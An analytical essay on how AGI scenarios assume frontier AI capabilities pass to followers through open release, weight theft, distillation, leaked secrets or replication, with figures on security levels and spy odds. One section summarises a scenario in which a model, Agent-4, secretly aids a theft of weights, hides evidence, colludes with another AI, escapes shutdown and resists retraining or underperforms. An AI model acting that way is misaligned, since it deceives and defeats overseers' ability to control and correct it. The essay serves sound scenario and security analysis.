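# How AGI scenarios assume frontier AI capabilities reach followers

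## What a follower lacks, and five ways to get it

An AGI scenario is a written account of how artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as human experts in most fields) might arrive and what would happen next. Researchers, companies and think tanks write these scenarios to make vague expectations definite enough to dispute. Almost all of them describe a leader, usually an American company, and followers, which are developers or states whose best model is behind the leader's. The leader's best system is a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability anyone has reached at the time, whether or not it has been released.

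How a scenario ends depends heavily on how far the leader is ahead of the follower. A leader that is two years ahead can stop to find out whether its system is safe, but one that is six weeks ahead probably can't, or won't believe it can. Every author therefore has to assume something about channels, the routes by which a capability that the leader reached first gets to a follower. The assumption often gets only a sentence or two, even though the conclusions about security and keeping a lead depend on it.

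### The scenarios and their purposes

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) forecasts, month by month, a race between two fictional companies, the American OpenBrain and the Chinese DeepCent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024 to persuade Americans, especially their government, to guard AGI research like a national defence secret. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, compares two futures to argue for tighter chip export controls and for action against the copying of American models. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, wrote *The future of AI*, five scenarios with two endings each, so that policymakers could test their plans against very different futures. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues followed in July 2026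 with *AI 2040*, a plan for the United States and China to delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040.

A scenario's purpose affects what its choice of channel means. In a forecast, the channel is a guess at what would happen, and events can prove it wrong. The *AI 2027* team says its goal is predictive accuracy (2027 was its single likeliest year for AGI, with medians somewhat later), and the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, has since estimated that events are moving at about 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. In an argument for a policy, the author has a reason to dwell on the channels that the policy would close. Anthropic says which of its two futures it wants, and it sells access to the models whose copying it wants to stop. CFG picked its futures partly for their diversity, so a channel's presence in one of them doesn't mean that CFG considers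 it the likeliest. Counting the scenarios that depend on theft would therefore not show how many of their authors consider theft the likeliest channel.

### What goes into a frontier model

Training starts with a huge set of adjustable numbers. A program feeds in text, compares the model's prediction of the next fragment with the real one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this across trillions of words. Later, in post-training, the developer trains the model to follow instructions and gives it tasks that software can grade, such as coding problems, then adjusts the numbers again based on the grades.

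Training produces a file of learned numbers, called the model weights. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told American senators that the file for a leading model is several terabytes in size and that the training behind it costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, 2026). Anyone who has the file can run and modify the model without needing the team, the months of work or the money that produced it.

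Four things go into a frontier model. The first is compute, or computing power. *AI 2027* gives about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and its fictional company is building datacentres for training runs five hundred times that size. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, though a follower can rent compute it does not own. The second is data, which includes more than text from the internet. Toner lists curated examples by human writers, ratings that compare one answer with another, and text written by other AI models.

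Algorithms include the design of the model, the order of the training steps, and the small tricks that make a large run work. Developers used to publish most of this but now withhold much of it. The unpublished methods are called algorithmic secrets, and a valuable one may fit into a single sentence. The remaining input is skilled people, who know the secrets and also know what to try when those secrets aren't enough.

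A follower can be short of any of these, and authors disagree about which. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have world-class talent, cheap energy and plenty of data but are short of compute. How much a follower gains from a channel depends on what it lacks. In *AI 2027*, Russian spies routinely steal algorithmic secrets from American companies, but Russia gains little because it has no notable AGI project that could use them.

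### The five channels

In an **open-weight release**, a developer publishes a model's weights, and anyone can download and run them. Nobody can recall them afterwards. The developer may build in safeguards, but a user with the weights can remove them by retraining the model.

**Weight theft.** An intruder or an insider copies the same kind of file without the owner's consent. Scenario authors measure the defence on a scale from RAND, an American research institute. A developer at security level 1 (SL1) can keep out amateurs who have about $1,000 and a few days. At SL3 it can keep out criminal syndicates and disloyal employees with up to $1 million, and at SL5 it can keep out top-priority operations by the most capable states, with up to $1 billion and about a thousand people. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) splits the scale into one for weights and one for secrets.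 A developer reaches a level for weights if it would have a 95% chance of stopping the matching attacker over two months of attempts.

**Distillation.** The follower sends questions to the stronger model, usually as a paying customer, and trains its own model on the answers, without ever obtaining the stronger model's file. Developers routinely do this with their own systems to make smaller, cheaper versions. Toner stresses that distillation only supplies training data, which lets a follower shorten or skip some stages of its own work, and cannot copy a whole model.

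**Movement of people and secrets.** Researchers change employers and take what they know with them. Spies, bribed staff and intercepted messages belong here too. The quantities explain why this leak is so hard to stop. Dean sets about one kilobyte a month for the important secrets against two terabytes for the weights. (He calls that a ratio of about a million. His own figures make it two billion.)

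**Independent replication.** The follower does the research and training itself, using nothing from outside except public knowledge. This route is the easiest to overlook because outsiders can't easily tell whether a rival succeeded through its own work or through theft. Toner warns against basing policy on the idea that theft alone explains Chinese progress, because she considers Chinese scientists and engineers innovative.

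| Channel | What passes to the follower | Once or continuously | Can it reach a model that was never released? | What the follower must still supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight release | The weights of one model | Once per release | No | Compute to run and adapt the model; research to get beyond it |
| Weight theft | The weights of one model | Once per theft; the copy ages from that day | Yes | Compute to run the model and train successors; staff who can work without the original recipe |
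| Distillation | Answers that serve as training data | Continuously, while access lasts | Only indirectly, through a released model that descends from it | A base model of its own, compute, a training pipeline, and access to the stronger model |
| Movement of people and secrets | Methods, ideas and know-how | Continuously through a spy in place; largely once through a new employee | Yes, as knowledge of how to build it | Compute, data and a full training run |
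| Independent replication | Nothing beyond public knowledge | Continuously, at the follower's own pace | Yes: the follower can match the capability without any contact | Everything |

The fourth column matters more in the scenarios than it may seem to. If the leader keeps its best model in-house to speed up its own research instead of selling it, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, open release and distillation give followers only weaker or older systems. Only theft, leaks and a follower's own research can still get it to the frontier. An author who expects leaders to keep selling their best models doesn't have this reason to discount distillation.

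### Calendar lead and capability gap

"Six months behind" can refer to a calendar lead or a capability gap. The calendar lead is the number of months since the leader had the follower's current capabilities. The capability gap is how much more progress the leader has made, and it can grow while the calendar lead stays the same.

In this example, one unit of progress is what human researchers achieve in a month without help from AI. Leader and follower both advance one unit a month, and the follower is six months behind, so the gap is six units. On 1 January the leader automates much of its research and jumps to ten units a month. The follower goes through the same stages six months later. By the end of June the leader has added 60 units, while the follower has just reached the leader's 1 January position. The follower is still six months behind, but the gap has grown from six units to 60.

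Forecasters call the ten in this example an AI R&D progress multiplier, meaning how many times faster algorithmic progress runs with AI assistance than without it. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines it by comparing two versions of the same leading project, one that can use AI in its research and one that can't. Neither can add much compute. If the first makes as much progress in one week as the second makes in five, the multiplier is 5. The measure includes time spent waiting for experiments, so AI that writes code a hundred times faster raises the multiplier by far less than a hundred.

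The leader's multiplier converts its calendar lead into a gap in algorithmic progress, measured in months of unassisted work. If *m* is the multiplier and *L* the calendar lead in months, the gap is *m* × *L* when *m* is constant. When *m* changes, the gap is the sum of its monthly values over the last *L* months. In *AI 2027*, the calendar lead shrinks while the gap grows. In mid-2026 DeepCent is six months behind a leader with a multiplier of about 1.5, so the gap is about nine unassisted months. In August 2027 it is only two months behind, but the leader's multiplier has risen from 10 in June to 25, so the gap is somewhere between 20 and 50 unassisted months.

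This is why a few months matter so much in scenarios with automated research. Dean expects American companies to tighten their security in 2026 because, although their lead over China is still about six months, a lead in research speed can compound. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner says a lead of one to two years would leave a reasonable margin for getting safety right, while one to two months would leave none. People in the industry seem to expect a lead nearer the short end. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo asked an audience of about a hundred, some 40% of them from leading AI companies, how far ahead of its rivals a company would be on fully automating its research. The typical answer was about three months, of which the company would give up only a third for safety. A show of hands is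 weak evidence, but at a multiplier of 25, three months would equal more than six years of unassisted algorithmic work.

The multiplier covers only algorithms, which *AI 2027* counts as about half of all progress, so a tenfold speed-up in algorithms means roughly a fivefold speed-up overall. It also measures relative speed. A leader with a multiplier of 100 reaches diminishing returns a hundred times sooner, and if it stops making progress, the follower can catch up without stealing anything. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast a multiplier of 5 for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, 25 for one that outperforms the best AI researchers, and 250 and 2,000 for two later stages. They concede that the forecast relies heavily on intuition, and they published a new model in December 2025.

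### How to find the decisive channel

A scenario may mention every channel but depend on only one, without which the follower would not stay close enough to change the outcome. A reader can test whether a channel is decisive by removing it from the story, keeping the other assumptions, and asking whether the follower could still have arrived in time by another route. If it could, the scenario does not depend on that channel.

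The first case is "Decentralised mayhem", one of CFG's endings. In 2027 a company called FrontierAI achieves a breakthrough in AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Rivals hire away its researchers and learn the secrets behind it. Four months later OmniAI, an open-weight developer, has a comparable model and publishes the weights. By December outsiders have removed the safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows. This ending depends on the open release, because the hackers would otherwise have had no model to modify. The hiring mainly affects the timing, since OmniAI would probably have needed longer without it, but the hacking could still have happened.

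Anthropic comes close to running the test on its own scenarios. Chinese models trail American ones by a few months in its bad future and by 12 to 24 months in its good one. But the good future removes two kinds of Chinese access, to American models (chiefly through distillation) and to American chips (through smuggling and datacentres abroad). A follower needs its own supply of chips whichever channel it uses. Anthropic gives no figure for closing off distillation alone, so its paper cannot show that distillation is decisive, only that the two kinds of access together might be.

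The test can also mislead. If either of two channels would have been enough, removing only one changes nothing, so their importance shows only when both are removed. The test also assumes that the leader wants to keep the follower out, whereas in *AI 2040* the AI Futures Project has all AI research made public so that dozens of companies can catch up. Even *AI 2027*, which seems the easiest case, involves more than one channel. Its Chinese follower steals the weights of an unreleased model in a single operation in February 2027, but by then its spies have been sending home algorithmic secrets for years.

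## Theft of model weights as the decisive channel

In *AI 2027*, Chinese intelligence agencies plan the theft long before February 2027. In mid-2026, DeepCent is six months behind OpenBrain. China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, some of it in smuggled or older chips that are harder to work with, and its leader has just begun to nationalise AI research so that companies share chips, data and methods. DeepCent is still losing ground on algorithms because its models speed up research less than OpenBrain's research model, Agent-1, does. DeepCent is behind partly because it lacks OpenBrain's model, so the agencies set out to steal it.

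China thinks it can probably steal model weights only once, because OpenBrain would notice the theft and raise its security. It can take Agent-1 now or wait for a better model, at the risk that OpenBrain's defences will be too strong by then. By the scenario's own numbers, waiting is better if the later theft succeeds. Suppose China has no other help from AI, and can either steal Agent-1 in August 2026 and do research 1.5 times as fast, or steal Agent-2 six months later and do research three times as fast. By February, the early theft has yielded the equivalent of three extra months of unassisted work. The late theft then gains a month and a half on it every month and draws level in April.

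China waits before stealing OpenBrain's model weights. By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2 and keeps it in-house, partly because the safety team finds that the model might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped. The company briefs American officials in February. The President adds security requirements to OpenBrain's defence contract, but China steals Agent-2's weights before the requirements have any effect. Russia also tries but fails, because it started too late and infiltrated the wrong places.

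### What the theft changes in the story

An AI agent monitoring OpenBrain's network traffic detects the transfer, and the company tells the White House. The government puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team. The President also authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage at first because China has already moved 40% of its AI compute to a development zone with no outside connections. Both countries reposition forces around Taiwan. In the security supplement, Dean expects the sabotage to work better as American models improve, slowing DeepCent's research by 3% in April 2027, 10% in August and 40% in December.

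The theft matters most in October. By then OpenBrain's safety researchers have evidence that Agent-4, its newest model, is working against the company, and they want to stop using it. Opponents of a pause argue that DeepCent is only two months behind and that pausing could hand China the lead. That argument would be much weaker without the theft. If DeepCent were still six months behind in October, it would be where OpenBrain was in April, when AI made OpenBrain's research about 5 times as fast, compared with about 50 times by September. OpenBrain could have stopped for several months to investigate Agent-4 and still been ahead.

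The theft comes close to deciding how the story ends. It is the only channel in the story that gives DeepCent a model that can speed up its research straight away. But China's spies also narrow the lag by sending home the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4, and OpenBrain's leaders might have found a six-month lead too short as well.

In AI 2027, stealing Agent-2's weights doesn't give DeepCent more chips, and the company still moves at only half of OpenBrain's pace. By August, China concludes that it will have to train its own models from then on.

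According to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), someone who has a model's weights needs only two more things to use it. One is enough compute to run the model, which RAND estimated at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The other is the architecture, the layout of the network before training begins, which is harder to keep secret than the weights and which a thief might be able to work out from them.

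*Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee's quick overview of motives, argues that a state such as Russia could not profit from selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and scale to compete with OpenAI on price. An unreleased model might be an exception, but the victim could then release its own best model and undercut the thief. Banerjee also thinks a thief would learn little about how to do AI research from the weights alone. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes, however, that weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

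Neither of Banerjee's points undermines the motive for theft in *AI 2027*. DeepCent wants to run thousands of copies of Agent-2 as researchers, not to sell or study the model, and it can't rent them because OpenBrain doesn't sell access. The theft plot therefore depends on two assumptions unrelated to security: that models become good enough to speed up research a lot, and that the leader keeps the best ones to itself.

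### The security levels and the forecast for weights

The scale of security levels comes from the same RAND report. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior people at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, listed the ways each might get at the weights, and asked the experts how feasible each way was for each class. They say that attackers lie along a continuum, so a developer can be well above one level and still short of the next.

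The last two columns of the table show when the fictional companies first reach each level for weights in Dean's forecast, which gives values for six dates between December 2024 and December 2027.

| Level | Strongest attacker it stops | What that attacker can spend | OpenBrain is there by | DeepCent is there by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 and several days | December 2024 | December 2025 |
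| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or low-priority attacks | $10,000 and several weeks | December 2024 | December 2026 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | $1 million, several months, about 10 people | December 2026 | December 2026 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by state hackers and intelligence agencies | $10 million, a year, about 100 people | August 2027 | April 2027 |
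| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion, several years, about 1,000 people | December 2027 | December 2027 |

More than 100 state operations of the SL4 kind take place around the world every year. OpenBrain has SL3 security at the time of the theft, which leaves it vulnerable even to these routine operations, and China mounts a much larger one. The theft's success is therefore less surprising than its failure would be.

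A lot depends on whether SL3 is a fair guess for a leading company in early 2027. In December 2024, Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL2 and Google perhaps at SL3. His main reason was that about 1,000 employees at such a company could interact with the weights in their daily work, and a company hasn't reached SL3 until it can stop any one of them from taking the weights. He expected little change in 2025, because openly released Chinese models were close to the American ones, so there seemed to be less to protect, and because researchers worked faster when many of them had access. He expected companies to tighten security in 2026 by doing the hard part of SL3, which is restricting the fast internet connections out of the datacentres.

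He estimates that reaching SL5 from there would take about 12 months, and only if the government made it a top priority after the theft. He expects China to reach SL5 slightly earlier because it fears American sabotage, involves the state sooner, and has one main site to protect, while American datacentres are far apart.

The 12-month figure rests partly on two small polls at AI security workshops. Of the 27 participants who answered the questions on theft and SL5 in November 2024, 78% agreed that a state would most likely steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030, and 63% agreed that no company would successfully put SL5 in place without legal pressure and government help. Only 22% thought that SL5 would take less than six months for an entire frontier project, even if AI security became the government's first defence priority with a budget of more than $100 billion. In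 January 2025, a group of ten put the chance at 33% that the government would step in urgently and reach SL5 within six months once it knew China had stolen a strong hacking model.

These answers are evidence against a quick fix, but much weaker evidence about whether it would take one year or three. The group of ten gave a 41.5% chance that a cluster the size of Stargate, OpenAI's large datacentre project, would meet SL5 before 2028. Dean raised that figure because his scenario has faster AI progress and a more active government. Even the group he asked therefore thought SL5 by December 2027 was less likely than not, and it becomes likely only if one accepts the rest of his scenario. People who go to AI security workshops may also be more worried than other security professionals.

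Dean also assumes that the Americans learn of the theft almost at once. This assumption deserves more attention because it is the reason security improves after February. The group of ten thought there was a 47% chance that the government would learn of such a theft within a month, and Dean raised this slightly for the scenario. If nobody noticed, the pressure for SL5 would be weaker and the thieves could come back.

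### Why nobody steals Agent-3

After the February attack, the Americans need a defence that works before SL5 is ready. OpenBrain closes many of the fast connections out of its datacentres. A similar attack would then need more than three months to copy out the Agent-3 file, which is about 10 terabytes, over the slower connections that remain. This satisfies SL4 for weights, which requires a developer to withstand an ordinary state operation for two months. The intelligence agencies expect advance warning of a top-priority operation of the SL5 kind, but *AI 2027* doesn't claim that the slower connections would stop one.

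The defence limits how fast data can leave, so stealing a file of size *S* at rate *r* takes *S*/*r*. Ten terabytes in three months is about 3.3 terabytes a month, or 1.3 megabytes a second, which is slower than many home internet connections. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would be out in about nine days. To make the smaller model take three months to steal, OpenBrain would have to cut the rate to a tenth, and at some point the limit starts to interfere with the company's own work.

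Models may well shrink. Dean forecasts that the frontier model will fall from 10 terabytes in April 2027 to 8 in August and 5 in December, as automated research produces smaller networks with the same ability. At the old rate, stealing five terabytes would take six and a half weeks, less than the two months that define the level. In his forecast, OpenBrain therefore has to keep tightening its limits to stay at the same level.

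An attacker doesn't need to wait for smaller models either. Storing each number in half as many bits halves the file size, though it lowers quality somewhat. If much of a model's skill comes from post-training, he may not need the whole file, because he could collect the model's answers and use them to train a base model he already has. Under the same upload limit, he could send out forty gigabytes of text, or several billion words, in about nine hours. How much skill this would carry over is unclear, because experts disagree about whether future models will owe more to post-training or to the enormous first stage of training. If post-training matters more, an upload limit protects the less valuable part of the model.

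The case for a single theft is stronger when it rests on timing rather than transfer speed. By August DeepCent is only two months behind, so a copy that takes more than three months to transfer would be worse than what DeepCent already has. Only three models are worth stealing before December 2027 (Agent-2, Agent-3 and Agent-4), which leaves few opportunities for an operation that takes months to prepare. Given the extra guards after February as well, China could reasonably decide that a second attempt isn't worth the effort.

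But this reasoning holds only if the file is big and the lag is short. With the one-terabyte model, the copy arrives nine days old, and DeepCent gains about seven weeks on its rival. If the lag were six months instead of two, even a three-month-old copy would cut it in half. Upload limits are most useful against a follower that is already close, and much less useful against one that is far behind and in no hurry. They also don't stop someone from walking out with a disk, and in August 2027 some Chinese officials in the story propose physically infiltrating a datacentre. So a second theft seems quite plausible under the scenario's own assumptions, and more plausible as models get smaller.

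A company that sells its best model would find it harder to secure. RAND points out that commercial models have to be available online at all times, which limits how far anyone can isolate them. OpenBrain can close its connections because Agent-2 and Agent-3 work mainly for OpenBrain. Keeping its best model in-house also leaves China no way to rent it.

### When the model helps the thief

Steven Veld reworked the plot in the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). His two main changes are that OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it and that Agent-4 doesn't accept being shut down. He kept the dates the same so that readers can see the effects of these changes.

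China, which starts more than six months behind, again steals Agent-2 early in 2027. DeepCent adapts it and calls the result Deep-1. The White House sends security staff to all three American companies, which keep racing one another. In September OpenBrain develops Agent-4, whose goals conflict with those of its makers. Agent-4 thinks they may find out and considers escaping by copying its weights to outside computers. It keeps that plan for an emergency because an escaped copy would have few chips, no powerful allies and no excuse if caught.

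Chinese attempts to steal weights are frequent, and OpenBrain relies heavily on Agent-4 for its security, so Agent-4 is able to let the next attempt succeed and hide the evidence. OpenBrain doesn't know about the theft, and even the Chinese hackers don't know that they had help. DeepCent gives the stolen model to Deep-1 to study, and the two models secretly agree to work together. By November the stolen model has put China ahead for the first time.

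Meanwhile the American government has ordered OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down, and DeepCent freezes its copies too, but Agent-4 has already sent its weights to some cryptocurrency farms and small cloud providers. On 5 November it publishes the weights on model-sharing sites, file-sharing networks and underground forums. It then writes to the leaders of several dozen countries to offer its services. Washington threatens sanctions and offers other governments access to 15% of American AI compute if they open their datacentres to inspection. More than a dozen, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse and start using Agent-4 for minor tasks.

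Veld considers these events the most likely outcome once the two changes are in place. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who worked on both scenarios, call the events at least plausible. Kokotajlo finds the politics a bit too fast and too optimistic, but he accepts the criticism of his own scenario. He says that in the ending of *AI 2027* where humans regain control, Agent-4 just gives up when they decide to shut it down, and he thinks a real system of that kind would probably look for a way to resist.

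The second theft is a problem for the idea of security levels. The scale classifies attackers by their money, people and time, and it covers human insiders, but it has no class for a model that guards its own weights. OpenBrain could spend all of 2027 improving its defences and still lose the weights if Agent-4 runs those defences. Dean warns that by the time models are far better than people at security, they may also write most of the security code and could put hidden weaknesses into it.

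His odds of a model escaping by itself are lower than Veld's story might suggest. He gives OpenBrain's best model a 1% chance in April 2027, 4% in August and 30% in December. He gives DeepCent's 10% in December, lowered from the 50% its capability alone would have implied because DeepCent has SL5 by then. The group of ten thought that a model could break out of an SL4 datacentre once it could succeed half the time at hacking problems that would take a top team of five about 300 days. Nobody has measured anything like that, so these numbers are little more than organised guesses. Veld's plot also doesn't need a direct escape from OpenBrain. Agent-4 only has to do its job badly once, which is surely easier than breaking out.

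### Does an AI that spreads itself add a channel?

In this comparison, a channel is a route by which a capability reaches a follower. Agent-4 spreads in three ways, but only two of them are channels. When it lets Chinese hackers in, DeepCent gets the weights through theft, with Agent-4 as the insider. When it publishes the weights, every government and company gets what an open-weight release would have given them, but without the owner's consent. While its copies sit on cryptocurrency farms, no developer or state gains the capability.

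So self-spreading is better seen as a new possible cause of theft or open release than as a sixth channel. The difference still matters for predicting a lag. Weight theft normally depends on how capable and determined the follower is, so a small country without good hackers can leave it out of its plans. In Veld's scenario, that country receives a frontier model by e-mail. The timing depends on when the model detects a threat to itself, which neither the leader nor the follower controls.

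The follower also gets less than it would from an ordinary theft. A developer that steals weights can normally retrain the model for its own purposes. Agent-4 can resist retraining, and it refuses or secretly underperforms on tasks that don't suit its goals. Its hosts therefore have a very capable system that they don't control and that works for them only as long as doing so serves those goals.

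There is some early evidence that fairly ordinary AI models can set up running copies of themselves. Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, described an experiment in which researchers told AI systems to "replicate yourself" and then left them alone. A system built on Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded in half of ten trials, and one built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 in 90%. But both companies had already published those weights, and the researchers had asked for the copying, so the experiment did not test whether a model could get out of a guarded datacentre or would try to without being told.

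### Thefts and defences outside the scenarios

RAND counted at least one case by early 2024, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. It cites press reports on a Meta language model that appeared online in March 2023 and on a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. RAND doesn't attribute either leak to a state. Both companies also publish models on purpose, so these cases are weak evidence of how well a developer could protect weights it was determined to keep private.

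Neither RAND's count nor the forecast by Dean includes a confirmed theft of frontier weights by a state, and at the start of 2026 Veld still treated the first one as a future event. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because copying a file leaves the original in place, a state has good reason to keep quiet about the theft, and a company might too. Most of the workshop participants expected such a theft before 2030, so the absence of a public case by 2026 doesn't contradict them.

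Anthropic gives the clearest public example of what a developer claims for its own defences. In May 2025 it announced protections at ASL-3, the third level of its safety scale. The security measures were meant to protect against criminal groups, corporate spies and broad, untargeted state campaigns. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that about a week earlier the company had relaxed the standard, which no longer required protection against an employee who wanted to steal the weights and had any access to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic called the change minor. Greenblatt was less sure, because outsiders don't know how many employees have that access.

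The number matters because insiders are the reason Dean gave for keeping companies at SL2 in his forecast. A developer that excludes many staff from the standard hasn't fully reached SL3, however well it defends against outside hackers. His guess for 2025 therefore looks reasonable for Anthropic, although one company's policy is weak evidence about the industry. Anthropic did not promise that its ASL-3 standard would stop an attack like the one in *AI 2027*, a state operation aimed at one company's best model.

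## Algorithmic secrets and the people who carry them

After the theft, OpenBrain's main defence is a limit on how fast data can leave its datacentres, but this doesn't protect its algorithmic secrets. If ten terabytes take three months to get out, a kilobyte takes less than a thousandth of a second. Dean counts a developer's secrets as breached once an attacker has more than one of the month's ten most useful kilobytes. A kilobyte is about 170 words of plain text, which an employee could memorise.

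Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks leaks of algorithmic secrets matter more than weight theft, at least until AI can do AI research. In *Situational Awareness*, he concludes that such leaks are probably the most likely way for China to stay competitive.

### Why Aschenbrenner puts secrets first

His argument is mostly about timing. In 2024, a stolen copy of GPT-4 would have done little for China without the training methods behind it. He thought the weights worth stealing would be those of a system that could automate AI research, which might be three or four years away. But companies were already working out how to build that system. He expected them to run short of training text and to get past the shortage with synthetic data, self-play and reinforcement learning (training by trial and graded result). A rival that learned those methods in 2024 would still have them in 2027. He therefore thought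 secrets needed the highest protection years before weights did, although he also wanted work on weight security to start at once because it would take so long.

He thought algorithmic secrets had very little protection. Thousands of people at American companies knew the most important ones, hardly anyone checked their backgrounds, and researchers talked about their work at parties in San Francisco. Friends told him that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had emailed nearly everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to offer them senior jobs. He forecast that the key breakthroughs for AGI would leak to China within 12 to 24 months.

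In Aschenbrenner's historical example, the physicist Enrico Fermi measured graphite's absorption of neutrons in 1940 and reluctantly agreed not to publish the result. A few months later, a German physicist got the same measurement wrong and had no published result to check it against. The German bomb project therefore turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner believes doomed it. The example slightly overstates the value of secrecy, because the outcome also depended on the German mistake.

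He also considers the theft of weights decisive, because China could steal the weights of an automated researcher and wipe out any American lead, even if it were far behind. Perfect protection of secrets would therefore still leave China a way to catch up later. Secrets determine how close China stays until research is automated, and after that a single theft of weights could matter more.

### What the secrets are worth in compute

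Aschenbrenner estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to roughly a third each year. He expects American companies to be years ahead if they can keep their secrets, and thinks that lead would be worth having 10 to 100 times as much compute. By comparison, he thinks chip export controls raise costs for Chinese developers perhaps threefold.

The range depends on how long a lead he assumes. At his rate, a lead of *t* years in methods is equivalent to 10^(0.5*t*) times as much compute, so a factor of 10 implies a two-year lead and a factor of 100 a four-year lead. A six-month lead, which matches DeepCent's lag in mid-2026 in *AI 2027*, gives a factor of only 1.8, less than he attributes to export controls. But if AI made the leader's algorithmic progress ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress, or about 300 times the compute.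 His estimate is therefore too high if rivals are close and research is slow, but could be too low if AI speeds up research as he expects.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tests statistically how much of a model's performance comes from training compute and how much from company-specific advantages. At the frontier, training compute explains 80 to 90% of the differences in performance between models. Company-specific effects explain 14 to 18% of the differences overall. The gaps between developers are much wider among smaller models, where some use compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others.

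This suggests that a follower at the frontier should worry more about chips than about secrets. But a method that leaks within months helps everyone, so in data like these it would look like shared progress rather than one company's advantage. We would therefore expect small company-specific effects if secrets are worth little, but also if they are valuable and companies fail to protect them.

### How his forecast has fared

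The 24 months ended in June 2026, and the outcome is hard to judge. One of the methods he wanted to protect, reinforcement learning for long reasoning, spread quickly. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, months after OpenAI's o1. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a blogger who checked the essay's predictions against events up to May 2026 argues that China caught up through published papers and reverse engineering. If so, Aschenbrenner was right that capabilities would spread but wrong about how, and tighter security at the laboratories wouldn't have prevented it.

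If that is right, secrecy offers little protection against a capable rival. But the blogger says Aschenbrenner predicted a theft of weights, when he put algorithmic secrets first. The blogger also offers no evidence that rules out leaks, since a company could publish the same paper whether or not it had picked up a hint from a former OpenAI employee. Aschenbrenner's forecast of leaks lacks evidence here too, because nobody has publicly documented a leak of this method.

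He also expected the American government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. That deadline has not passed, but by May 2026 the blogger had found that the laboratories had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars, and export controls on chips had loosened.

### The odds of a spy

Guesses about how many insiders already work for China vary widely. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quotes, assumes that China downloads all American AI research every night. Dean estimates that about 1,000 people at the leading American company had broad access to its secrets in 2024, and expects about 2,000 through 2026. He assumes that 0.5% of them leak to China at first, roughly the rate of spies among the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project, and that this share will peak at 1% in 2026. This implies about five informants in 2024 and 20 in 2026.

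In 2027, AI takes over much of the research, so OpenBrain can cut the number of people with access, first to 200 and then to about 100. Dean expects China to keep one spy in place until August 2027, when the second cut removes the spy's access.

If each of *n* people is a spy with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one spy is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| People with access | Chance of at least one spy at 0.5% | Chance of at least one spy at 1% |
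|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 18% |
| 30 | 14% | 26% |
| 100 | 39% | 63% |
| 200 | 63% | 87% |
| 2,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Cutting access from 200 people to 100 helps less than it seems to. If each person has a 1% chance of being a spy, the smaller group still probably contains one. If OpenBrain ignored loyalty when choosing who stays, a lone spy would have a 50% chance of keeping access, so Dean's forecast depends on good vetting or luck. Dean's standard for security is a 95% chance that the group contains no spy. At a 1% rate, only a group of five or fewer would meet that standard. A group of 100 would need a rate below about one in 2,000.

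Aschenbrenner is more hopeful because he thinks only dozens of people need to know the key details of any one breakthrough. With 30 people, the chance that at least one is a spy is about one in four. That is far better than Dean's starting point, but still not safe.

The formula also treats spies as if they turned up at random. An intelligence service that needs one informant can keep trying until it has one, and it will try hardest with the people who know most. As the group shrinks, each member becomes a more attractive target. But a company can watch 100 people much more closely than 2,000.

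### What it would take to keep a secret

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 experts how attackers could get hold of algorithmic insights, RAND's term for such methods and know-how, and what would stop them. The team lists 44 ways attackers could do this, most of which also threaten weights. Six are specific to insights, and five of those involve watching or talking to people: surveillance from outside the building, surveillance from inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, drawing a researcher out in conversation, and making use of former employees. The sixth is poisoning training data so that a model later reveals the secrets.

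A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, and RAND's second security level for weights already bans copies on laptops. It can't confine its methods this way, because researchers write them into code, discuss them in messages, put them on slides and remember them. The most valuable ideas can also be brief. The experts pointed out that the central idea of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. They also rated several attack methods as feasible even for amateurs, including using exposed passwords and former employees, because these depend more on the defender's carelessness than on the attacker's skill.

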